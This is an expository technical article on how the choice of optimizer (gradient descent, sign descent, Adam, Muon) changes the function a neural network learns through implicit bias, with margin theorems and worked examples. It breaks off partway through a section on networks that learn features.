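# How the choice of optimizer changes the function a neural network learns from the same data

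## Why the same data can yield different functions

A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine what output it gives for each input, such as a label for an image or a prediction of the next word in a passage. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. At each step, an optimizer makes a small change to every weight using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight grows. Researchers have mostly judged optimizers, such as stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon, by how quickly they reduce the loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer also affects what kind of solution training reaches.

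The optimizer can affect which function a network learns because modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their network uses ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero otherwise. The construction projects every input onto a line and places the threshold of one unit just below each of the resulting points. The lowest point activates only the first unit, so the first output weight can be chosen to give that point the right label. Each point further up the line activates one more unit, whose output weight can be chosen to correct the error that the earlier units leave at that point.

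The theorem also applies to new inputs. Given n training examples and m unlabelled inputs, a network with 2(n + m) + d weights can match every training label and assign any labels to the new inputs. With two classes and 100 new inputs, this gives 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) that all fit the training set perfectly, and any two of them disagree on at least one new input.

Practical image classifiers can also fit the same data with many different functions. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. A network of about 1.65 million weights still learned every label, but it did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, without any explicit method for keeping the solution simple, the same network classified about 86% of new photographs correctly. It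 could also have fit the true labels with functions that do poorly on new photographs, so something steered training away from those functions. The optimizer is one candidate, along with the architecture, the starting weights and the data.

### Weights and functions

The learned function is the map from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes. Different weights can compute the same function, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves every output unchanged. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also has no effect on any output.

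So a large distance between two sets of weights does not show that two optimizers learned different things. The comparison has to be between outputs, on inputs outside the training set, since on the training set both networks may be right everywhere. For networks that output numbers, a natural measure is the root-mean-square gap between their predictions,

$$D(f,g)=\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2\right]^{1/2},$$

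and for classifiers it is the share of inputs on which their labels differ. Either measure depends on the inputs chosen. Two networks may agree on ordinary test images and part ways on unusual ones.

### The update rules

Write $w_t$ for the weights after step t, $g_t$ for the gradient computed at $w_{t-1}$, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient on the whole training set and moves against it:

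$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same formula to a small random batch of examples, so each step takes little compute but is noisy. Momentum replaces the current gradient $g_t$ in the update with a decaying sum of current and past gradients, $b_t = \mu b_{t-1} + g_t$. Gradient components that keep the same sign across batches build up, while the noise partly cancels.

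In all of these, a weight with a gradient a thousand times larger moves a thousand times further. Sign descent removes that proportionality. It keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

Adam is a smoothed relative of sign descent. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it, the optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

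$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2 .$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing the first average by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^t$. If $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ stand for the corrected averages, the update is

$$w_t = w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Kingma and Ba's default values are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero.

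On Adam's first step, $m_1=(1-\beta_1)g_1$, and bias correction divides this by $1-\beta_1$, so $\hat m_1=g_1$. Similarly, $\hat v_1=g_1^2$. Without the tiny ε, the update is $-\eta\, g_1/|g_1| = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$, so the first step is sign descent. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, the averages ignore past gradients, so $\hat m_t=g_t$ and $\hat v_t=g_t^2$ at every step, and Adam is sign descent throughout. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this reduction to make Adam tractable in proofs, and much of the theory about "Adam" is strictly about sign descent.

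With the usual constants, sign descent and Adam behave differently when gradients are noisy. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient alternates between +1 and −1. Sign descent moves the weight a full step back and forth, but Adam hardly moves it because the average gradient is near zero while the average square is one. If the constant ε is far larger than the typical gradient, Adam's denominator is nearly fixed, so Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. AdamW, a variant of Adam, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. It has long been the standard optimizer for language models, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), though Muon has begun to replace it.

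Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $USV^\top$, where U and V hold output and input directions and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths, the singular values. Muon forms a momentum matrix $B_t=\mu B_{t-1}+G_t$ from the gradient matrices $G_t$, decomposes it as $USV^\top$, and discards the strengths:

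$$W_t = W_{t-1}-\eta\,UV^\top .$$

Muon thus takes a step of the same size in every direction present in the momentum. An exact decomposition at each step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which applies a polynomial that pushes each singular value toward 1 without changing the directions. Very small singular values may not reach 1. Muon also trains only part of a network. *BMuon* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which AdamW still trains the biases, normalization parameters, embeddings and output layer, so a "Muon-trained" model is trained by both optimizers.

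We can illustrate how much the three geometries differ with a gradient matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignoring momentum and the learning rate.

| Rule | Matrix subtracted from the weights | Its singular values |
|---|---|---|
| GD | rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Sign descent | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

GD moves three times as far along the stronger direction as along the weaker one, while Muon moves equally far along both. Sign descent makes the entries of the update equal in size, which in this case removes the weaker direction.

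Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, put these rules in one framework. Each picks the change Δ that minimizes

$$g^\top\Delta+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

that is, the change that lowers the loss most for its size, where λ sets the penalty on size. What differs is the norm, the definition of size. Ordinary Euclidean length gives GD. Taking the largest single coordinate as the size gives sign descent, and taking the largest singular value gives the $UV^\top$ update that Muon approximates. The same choice of norm reappears in the theorems on which margin each optimizer maximizes in linear models.

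### Implicit bias

Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with input (2, 1) and target 5. Any weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ fit the example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. Training starts from (0, 0) with a squared-error loss. Every gradient is a multiple of the input (2, 1), so gradient descent can move only along that direction, and it stops at (2, 1). Sign descent moves both weights equally at each step, and with a learning rate of 1/3 it reaches (5/3, 5/3) in five steps. Given the new input (1, −1), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Both have zero training loss, so the data provides no basis for choosing between them.

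If ε were zero, Adam would stay on the same diagonal as sign descent, because dividing each gradient by its own running magnitude cancels the 2-to-1 ratio between them. Muon would move in the same direction as GD, because it equalizes the singular values of the update, and a matrix with one row has only one.

Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The optimizer can change the learned function only if the loss has more than one minimum and those minima include different functions. Pascanu and colleagues explain implicit bias by contrasting convex, bowl-shaped losses with the rugged losses of neural networks. They hold that the optimizer affects only speed on convex losses, while on rugged ones different paths can end in different minima. This contrast is a little too sharp, because the loss in the two-weight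 example is convex, but its minima form a line, and the optimizers reach different points on it.

The learned function also depends on the starting point. If both runs had started at (0, 5), the loss would already have been zero and neither optimizer would have changed the parameters.

### What "fixed data" leaves open

Holding the data fixed means using the same examples, labels and architecture. It also means using the same data augmentation (random crops and flips of images), since augmentation in effect adds examples. The starting weights, batch order, batch size, stopping time and strength of weight decay can still vary. Any of these can change the learned function even if the update rule stays the same, so a careful study matches them or varies them on purpose.

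Starting weights can drastically change the function a network learns from the same data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with plain SGD, once from random weights and once from weights produced by training on randomly labelled copies of the same images. Both runs reached 100% accuracy on the true training labels, but accuracy on new images was 85% from the random start and 56% from the other. Adding any two of momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the gap. No one starts a real training run from such weights, but the experiment shows that the data and the choice of SGD don't determine the learned function on their own.

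Weight decay needs particular care because it often changes along with the optimizer, as it may when someone replaces SGD with AdamW. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), language models that differed only in weight decay during pretraining sometimes had similar pretraining loss but performed differently after fine-tuning. Batch size changes how noisy the gradients are. Stopping time matters because a classifier keeps changing during training even after it has labelled every training example correctly. The loss can still fall as the classifier's confidence grows, and its predictions on other inputs can change too.

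### What makes a comparison fair

If one optimizer fits the training data better than another, their models will behave differently for that reason alone. Researchers can rule this out by comparing models at the same training loss, which is called matched loss. Equal training accuracy is a weaker condition, since two classifiers can both score 100% with quite different losses. Some studies instead match the error on held-out data, which tests a related question, whether models that look equally good are interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term underspecification for cases where one training procedure can return many models with equally strong held-out scores, which may then behave very differently in use.

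Learning rate schedules make it harder to compare optimizers at the same loss. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, and Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) warn in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that two optimizers can swap ranks as the rate falls. Stopping the faster one early, at the slower one's final loss, would compare a model in mid-schedule with a finished one. Training each to the end of its own schedule avoids that but may leave the losses unequal.

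Tuning also makes optimizers hard to compare. Wen and colleagues point out that the best settings for one optimizer may be poor for another, so reusing them puts the second optimizer at a disadvantage. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) observes that some optimizers, such as Adam, contain others, such as SGD with momentum, as special or limiting cases, and that the more general one can never do worse if its settings are tuned thoroughly enough. Adam's behaviour therefore varies with its settings, and a finding about its implicit bias applies to particular values of β₁, β₂ and ε. A search for the lowest validation loss may select values that make Adam behave much like SGD with momentum.

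Finally, two runs of the same optimizer also disagree. A random seed sets the starting weights and the batch order, and a new seed gives a somewhat different function. A gap between an SGD model and an Adam model means little until one knows how far apart two SGD models are. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, build this baseline into their study of models that forecast stock volatility. They tune each optimizer separately for each architecture, train with 13 seeds per configuration, and compute three quantities from the distance D defined above. $W_A$ is the average distance between two runs of optimizer A, $W_B$ is the same for B, and $C_{AB}$ is the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. Their ratio is

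$$R_{AB}=\frac{C_{AB}}{(W_A+W_B)/2}.$$

If both optimizers produced functions from the same distribution, R would be about 1. But because the denominator is an average, R can exceed 1 even when switching optimizers changes the predictions no more than rerunning one of them does. For example, if runs of A lie 0.04 apart, runs of B lie 0.01 apart, and the cross-distance is 0.04, then R is 1.6. Cortesi and colleagues therefore also divide the cross-distance by the larger of the two W values, which gives 1 in this example. In other runs, they give both optimizers the same starting weights and batches, so the seed cannot explain any difference between their functions.

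### The Bayesian account

A rival view locates the choice among functions in the architecture, before any optimizer runs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, supply the definitions. A network with randomly drawn weights already computes some function, though usually not a useful one. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that this function is f:

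$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[M(\theta)=f]\;P_{\mathrm{par}}(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Here θ is a full set of weights, $P_{\mathrm{par}}$ is the distribution they come from, M maps weights to the function they compute, and the bracket equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so some functions take up far more of the space of weights than others, and P(f) measures each one's share. To make functions countable, Mingard and colleagues identify each with the labels it gives to the training inputs and a fixed test set. If a network gets every training label right, its function on 100 test inputs with two classes is a string of 100 zeros and ones. Networks with the same string count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs.

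The training set S enters through a likelihood, P(S | f), which is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 if it makes even one mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. If only three functions fit, with prior probabilities 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The data eliminate functions but never reorder the survivors. One could in principle sample from this posterior without any training, by drawing random weights over and over, throwing away every network that gets a training label wrong, and tallying the functions that remain.

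The optimizer distribution, $P_{\mathrm.OPT}(f\mid S)$, comes from training the network many times. Each run starts from random weights and stops after the first complete pass through the data that ends with no training errors, and researchers record the function the network has learned. The stopping rule is part of the definition, and Mingard and colleagues treat longer runs as a separate case, which they call overtraining.

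If this distribution matched the posterior for every optimizer, then SGD, Adam and Muon would all sample from the same distribution, determined by the architecture, the random draw of weights and the data. Changing the optimizer would then matter about as little as changing the random seed. Mingard and colleagues tested this prediction for SGD and several of its variants by training networks many thousands of times.

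## Theorems for linear models

A model with two weights can classify each input by the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose its only training point is x = (2, 1), with label +1, and both weights start at zero. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where the score s is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ multiplied by the label. This loss keeps falling as s grows but never reaches zero, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the labels, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$.

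As in the earlier two-weight example with squared error, GD moves along (2, 1), while sign descent and Adam with its stabilizing constant ε set to zero both move along (1, 1).

Scaling both classifiers so that the training point has a score of 1 gives weights of (0.4, 0.2) for GD and (1/3, 1/3) for sign descent and Adam. The new input (1, −1.5) then scores 0.1 with the first weights and −0.17 with the second, so the classifiers give it opposite labels. Their decision boundaries are about 18 degrees apart, so they would disagree on about one in ten new inputs if those inputs came evenly from all directions.

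### Margins and norms

Among all weights that give the training point a score of at least 1, (0.4, 0.2) has the smallest Euclidean length. The pair (1/3, 1/3) has the smallest max-norm, which is the size of the largest weight. The margin of a classifier is its lowest score on any training example, divided by the norm of its weights:

$$\gamma(w)=\min_i\frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\|w\|}.$$

Which direction has the larger margin depends on the norm:

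| Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), from GD | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1), from sign descent and Adam | 2.12 | 3 |

This pattern holds beyond one training point. A data set is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on any such data set and from any starting weights, GD converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, provided the learning rate is below a threshold that depends on the data.

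Training favors a large margin, even though the logistic loss has no term for it, because an example's influence on the weights shrinks as its score $s$ rises, roughly as $e^{-s}$. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of an equally large example with a score of 20. As the weights grow, these differences widen until only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, affect the direction of the weights. That direction then approaches the direction of a weighted sum of the support vectors, which Soudry and colleagues show is the max-margin direction.

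Other optimizers maximize the margin under other norms. In the framework of Bernstein and Newhouse, each update rule is steepest descent under its own norm: it lowers the loss as much as possible for a step of a given size in that norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for separable data and losses like the logistic, the norm determines the direction in which the weights converge.

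We can see why using the exponential loss, $L=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-s_i}$, which behaves like the logistic loss when the scores $s_i$ are high. Suppose training starts from zero weights and every step has norm η.

1. Let u be the weights of norm 1 with the largest possible margin, γ. Moving along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ, so the loss falls at a rate of at least γL.
2. Steepest descent reduces the loss at least as fast as any other step of the same norm, including a step along u. A small step therefore multiplies the loss by at most about $e^{-\gamma\eta}$.
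3. After steps whose sizes add up to S, the loss is at most about $e^{-\gamma S}$. No single example can contribute more than the whole loss, so every score is at least $\gamma S-\log n$.
4. The weights have norm at most S, because each step adds at most η to it. The margin is therefore at least $\gamma-(\log n)/S$, which approaches the maximum γ as S grows.

Sign descent limits the largest change to any single weight at each step. The max-norm margin is defined with the same norm, so sign descent maximizes it. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam also maximizes this margin if it uses the full training set at every step, has ε = 0 and β₁ no larger than β₂, and follows a suitable schedule of falling learning rates. If several weight directions tie for the largest margin, the theorem does not determine which one Adam approaches.

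For Muon, the relevant norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) credits *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) with the general result for linear classifiers with many classes, which covers the max, Euclidean and spectral norms. The result applies to Muon with an exact singular value decomposition. We can see the effect by putting the numbers from the two-weight example on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, so that the input has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). GD then keeps the diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while exact Muon makes them equal.

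With squared error, the norm no longer determines the solution in general. The loss reaches zero at finite weights, and GD stops at the solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. Steepest descent under another norm does not always stop at the closest solution in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example in which the end point depends on the learning rate and is not the closest solution even when the steps are infinitely small.

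### A task that adaptive methods get wrong

A different direction can lead to worse predictions, though it does not always. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a task where GD makes no errors on new data, while Adam can be wrong almost half the time. The same is true of AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older optimizers that also divide each gradient coordinate by a measure of its past size.

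Each example has label +1 with probability p, slightly above one half, and label −1 otherwise. Its features are:

- one feature equal to the label;
- two features that always equal 1;
- features that equal 1 for this example and 0 for every other, of which a positive example has one and a negative example has five.

Only the feature equal to the label helps predict it for new examples, because the constant features carry no information and the unique ones never appear again. A linear model trains on these examples with squared error, starting from zero weights.

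The first gradient is proportional to $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. With 600 positive and 400 negative examples, the entry of $u$ is 1,000 for the label feature, 200 for each constant feature, and +1 or −1 for each unique feature. An adaptive method with ε = 0 divides each entry by its size, which leaves only the sign. All three shared features therefore get the same positive weight, although the label feature matches the label in every example and the constant features match it in only 60%.

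The adaptive methods stay on this path because of the numbers of unique features. If every weight is +1 or −1 according to the sign of u, a positive example scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a negative one scores −1 + 2 − 5 = −4. Dividing the weights by 4 therefore fits every label exactly. All later gradients are multiples of u, so the weights remain equal in magnitude and stop at ±1/4.

GD instead reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. With two positive examples and one negative, the two solutions are small enough to work out by hand:

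| Method | Weights on the label feature and the two constants | Output for a new positive | Output for a new negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Both solutions fit the three training labels exactly, but the adaptive one labels every new example positive, so its error rate is 1 − p. This rate approaches one half as p does.

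More data helps GD but not the adaptive methods. With 600 positive and 400 negative examples, GD puts a weight of about 0.996 on the label feature and about 0.001 on each constant feature. The adaptive methods still put a weight of 1/4 on each of these features.

The construction proves that changing only the optimizer can make the difference between a perfect classifier and a nearly useless one, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Wilson and colleagues chose five unique features for negative examples so that the scores would be 4 and −4. Their proof also requires full-batch gradients and no stabilizer. They found smaller gaps in the same direction when they trained deep networks, where neither condition holds.

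### Accuracy with many classes

Kim, Song and Yun (2026) compare optimizers on less contrived data in *From Geometry to Generalization*. Their data has k classes in d dimensions, with k and d growing in proportion. Each class mean $\mu_i$ has independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Each training or test example equals its class mean plus Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction. The classifier has one row of weights per class and assigns an input to the class whose row gives the highest score.

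The comparison includes sign descent, full-batch Adam with ε = 0, exact Muon, and row-normalized GD, which rescales the gradient for each class's row to length 1. As d grows, the optimizers approach different classifiers:

- Row-normalized GD points each row along its class mean, $\mu_i$.
- Sign descent and Adam point it along $\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)$, so every coordinate counts equally.
- Muon equalizes the singular values of the matrix of class means, after subtracting their average.

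With equal noise in every direction, the best boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their means. Rows that point along the means produce this boundary, and the other two solutions distort it. For Adam, the angle between a row and its class mean follows from a short calculation. The cosine of the angle is

$$\frac{\sum_j|\mu_{ij}|}{\sqrt d\,\|\mu_i\|}\;\to\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80,$$

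because $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is the average size of a standard Gaussian number and $\|\mu_i\|$ is close to $\sqrt d$. The angle is therefore $\arccos\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 37 degrees. For Muon it depends on the ratio of classes to dimensions, and is about 21 degrees with twice as many classes as dimensions.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for large enough d and with high probability, row-normalized GD is strictly more accurate on new examples than sign descent, Adam or Muon. Squaring the cosine gives Adam's squared signal-to-noise ratio as 2/π, or about 64%, of the best available. Error rates shrink exponentially in the squared signal-to-noise ratio, so all the methods approach perfect accuracy as d grows, but Adam's error rate divided by that of row-normalized GD grows roughly as $e^{0.09\,d/r^2}$, where r is the strength of the test noise.

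In simulations with 60 classes in 20 dimensions, row-normalized GD did best on all 30 random data sets. Row normalization with momentum also gave the best predictions when Kim and colleagues trained only the output layer of a small language model. They do not include plain GD in the comparison or rank Adam against Muon, so the theorem doesn't show that GD beats Adam.

Adam can also be the more accurate optimizer when the coordinates along which the class means vary most also have the most test noise. The best boundary then gives these coordinates less weight than it would if the noise were equal, and Adam also shifts weight away from them because it equalizes all coordinates. Kim and colleagues describe the noise with a number λ, which is 0 when the noise is equal in all coordinates and 1 when it varies across them exactly as the class means do. If the variance of the class means is uneven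 enough across coordinates, Adam is less accurate below some threshold of λ and more accurate above it. For example, when this variance is 5.5 in a tenth of the coordinates and 0.5 in the rest, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.48.

Randomly rotating all the inputs undoes the reversal. Rotation does not change how hard the classes are to tell apart or how well row-normalized GD performs. But Adam treats each coordinate separately, so it benefits only when the noisy directions line up with the coordinates. Uneven noise alone does not help Adam. If the noise and the class means vary along unrelated random directions, row-normalized GD still does better under broad conditions. The better optimizer therefore depends on how the features represent the data, as well as on the data's shape.

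### Stabilizing constants

The results for Adam and Muon so far omit details of the algorithms people use in practice. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, for linear classifiers on separable data, practical Muon converges to GD's solution instead of the spectral one.

Practical Muon first divides the gradient matrix G by $\|G\|_F+\varepsilon$, where $\|G\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of all its entries together and ε is typically 10⁻⁷. Each of its five Newton–Schulz rounds then applies the polynomial

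$$p(s)=3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

to every singular value s. When s is extremely small, only the first term of the polynomial matters, and five rounds simply multiply s by 3.4445⁵, or about 485, instead of bringing it near 1.

On separable data the gradient shrinks toward zero, so its length eventually falls far below ε. The singular values are then tiny after the division, and the update is close to 485 G/ε, which is a GD step with a large learning rate. Wu and colleagues show that the remaining differences from GD add up to a finite amount. Muon's weights therefore stay within a fixed distance of a GD run while both grow without limit, so the two converge to the same direction. The result also holds with momentum.

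In the 2 × 2 example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, GD's solution has a weight ratio of 2 and exact Muon's has a ratio of 1. Implementation details change Muon's ratio. With a positive ε, it approached 2 in simulations of 500,000 steps, and began to do so earlier when ε was larger. With ε = 0 and five rounds of the polynomial, the ratio stays at about 0.62, which matches neither margin solution. The weaker feature gets more weight than the stronger one because the polynomial brings singular values only near 1 and does not preserve their order.

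Wu and colleagues can recover the spectral solution by using a simpler cubic polynomial and increasing the number of rounds during training. Their schedule requires 63 rounds by step 300,000, compared with the usual five.

The theorem's conditions are far from normal practice. For the logistic loss without momentum, it requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹ for inputs of length 1. The update resembles GD only when the gradient's length also falls well below 10⁻⁹, but gradients in language-model training stay much larger because no model predicts text perfectly. The result is therefore better evidence about the algorithm's behavior in the limit than about any language model trained with Muon.

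Adam's stabilizer, ε, has a similar effect, since Adam behaves like GD with momentum once the gradients are much smaller than ε. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that Adam with any positive ε ends at the Euclidean max-margin direction, but they set ε to zero because training rarely continues until the gradients are as small as 10⁻⁸, the usual value of ε. Both theorems are correct, but theirs describes the stage when the gradients are still much larger than ε, and the 2022 theorem describes the limit of a much longer run.

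### Mini-batches

With a suitable learning rate, SGD on small random batches reaches the same Euclidean max-margin direction as full-batch GD. Adam's bias, however, generally changes when small random batches replace the full dataset, as Baek, Song and Yun (2025) show in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*.

When Adam trains on one example at a time, weights that get gradients of opposite sign from different examples move less than they would under sign descent, because Adam averages the squares of the gradients it receives. Suppose two examples give gradients of +1 and −0.9 for the same weight. On the full batch, Adam receives their average, 0.05, and divides it by its own size, which gives a full step. With one example at a time, the average gradient is still 0.05, but Adam divides by the root of the average square, about 0.95, so the average step is about a twentieth as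 large.

Baek and colleagues study Adam with one example per step, no stabilizer and β₂ close to 1. Over one pass through the data, its movement is then approximately proportional to

$$-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \nabla L_i(w)^2}},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example i and the square, root and division apply to each coordinate separately. They call the algorithm that follows this rule exactly AdamProxy. If it settles on a direction, and the support vectors are linearly independent, that direction maximizes the margin under a norm that depends on the data:

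$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k M_k w_k^2,\qquad M_k=\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2x_{ik}^2}.$$

Here $c_i$ is example $i$'s share of the solution, and is zero unless the example is a support vector. The definition is circular, since the shares determine the norm and the norm determines the solution. A valid answer is a fixed point, where the shares that define the norm equal those in the resulting solution.

With the single training point (2, 1), the only share is 1, so M₁ = 2 and M₂ = 1. Minimizing $2w_1^2+w_2^2$ while keeping the score at 1 gives (1/3, 1/3), the same answer as sign descent. This is as it should be, because a batch of one is the full data set here. With more examples the answer varies:

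- If all the features of each example have the same size, as in (2, 2, 2, −2) and (3, 3, −3, −3), the denominator is the same for every weight. One-example Adam then reaches GD's Euclidean solution, while full-batch Adam reaches the max-norm one.
- On four examples that each have one large feature and three features of 0.1, one-example Adam reached the max-norm solution.
- On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, it reached neither, but came closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did.

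Baek and colleagues prove the Euclidean result for any β₁ ≤ β₂, under conditions on the loss and learning rate. For general data, their analysis covers only a batch size of one with β₂ near 1. Realistic batch sizes lie between one and the full dataset, where no simple rule yet gives the resulting direction.

Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if the average is long enough. Differences between batches largely cancel in the average before the sign discards the gradients' sizes. The proof requires the average's length to grow with the square of the number of batches per pass over the data. With 1,000 batches, the average's decay parameter β would have to be above 0.9999997, although 0.99 was enough in a simulation with ten examples.

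Li and colleagues find the same trade-off for steepest descent in general, including exact Muon. Larger batches or longer averaging bring the margin closer to the full-batch maximum. Without momentum, small batches can prevent the optimizer from classifying the training data correctly.

### Finite training

Most of these theorems describe only the limit of infinitely many steps. These are the results on the max-margin directions of GD, Adam and exact Muon, Kim and colleagues' accuracy ordering, and the results on practical Muon and one-example Adam. Wilson and colleagues' construction is an exception. The weights learned by adaptive methods have equal sizes from the first step, so the model classifies every new example as positive throughout training. With 600 positive and 400 negative examples, GD classifies every new example correctly after one step.

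GD approaches its limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues prove that, on almost all separable data sets, the distance between its direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Adam without a stabilizer is faster. When its learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on its margin gap that shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, so 10,000 steps reduce the bound by a factor of ten.

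Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show how long the max-norm phase lasts in full-batch training when Adam has a small positive ε. Adam's updates start to resemble GD's long before its classifier resembles GD's. With a learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the updates change after a number of steps proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, but the classifier needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε to come within a fixed distance of the best Euclidean margin. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the number of steps the classifier needs becomes exponential in a power of 1/ε.

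The delay arises because, by the time the updates change direction, the weights are already large and the gradients are tiny. We can calculate its length for the training point (2, 1), with a constant learning rate of 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸ and, for simplicity, β₁ = β₂ = 0. The weights move along (1, 1) for about 6,000 steps, until the gradient is as small as ε. They then move along (2, 1), but more and more slowly. It takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps for the predicted label of the test point (1, −1.5) to change to the one that GD gives.

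Simulations by Fan and Szepesvári show the same delay on eight random data sets. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, the classifier still had 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin left to close when its updates already pointed in almost the same direction as GD's. So for any realistic length of training on such data, the theorem with ε = 0 describes full-batch Adam better than the one with a positive ε, even though the second gives the true limit. The later drift can improve or worsen accuracy on new inputs, depending on the data, long after the classifier has labelled every training example correctly.

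## Theorems for networks that learn features

A linear model learns how to weight the features it is given. A network with hidden layers also learns the features, and its output depends on products of weights from different layers. The gradient for each weight is therefore proportional to the weights that multiply it. Under GD, the network learns a feature slowly while that feature's weights are small, and faster as they grow.

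A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies each of two input features by that feature's own weight twice, so that the score of an input is $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$. The only training point is again (2, 1), with label +1, and both weights start at 0.01. The derivative of this point's score is 4a with respect to a and 2b with respect to b, so GD increases a at twice the percentage rate of b. When b has grown tenfold, to 0.1, a has grown a hundredfold, to 1. The effective weights a² and b² are then 1 and 0.01.

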